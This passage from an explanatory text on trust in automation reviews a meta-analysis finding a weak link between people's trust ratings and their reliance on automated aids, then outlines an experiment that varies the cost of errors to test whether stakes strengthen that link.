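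Across many experiments, the link between trust and behaviour is weak. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used a system or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in behaviour. Random measurement error explains little of this weakness, because if both measures had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation would still be about 0.19.

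The argument could explain this, since few experiments put much at stake. But Patton did not sort the studies by risk, and there are other explanations. Participants in many experiments can see how often a system errs, as in the chemical plant, and so have little need to base their decisions on trust. The results also depend on how behaviour is measured. In three studies that recorded where people looked, those who trusted the automation more monitored it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Agreement may be a poor measure because people who check a correct recommendation end up agreeing with it, as do those who accept it without checking.

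### A test with three levels of stakes

A direct test would have to vary the stakes within one task and measure checking instead of agreement. As in the two-by-two design with invented prescriptions, participants could pay a small fee to check an aid's results, but each error they let through would cost them nothing, $1 or $20. To make trust vary independently of the stakes, researchers could have some people practise with an aid that makes few errors and others with one that makes many, then give everyone the same aid. They would ask about trust after the practice and before mentioning any money.

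Three levels of stakes are needed because two cannot distinguish the possible patterns. If Chancey's argument holds however high the stakes, trust should be unrelated to checking when an error costs nothing, and the link should be stronger at $1 and stronger still at $20. If people compare expected losses, the link should be strongest at $1 and weaker at $20, where even those who trust the aid have good reason to check it. If trust predicts checking equally well at all three levels, people act on their trust in a system whether or not they have anything to lose.
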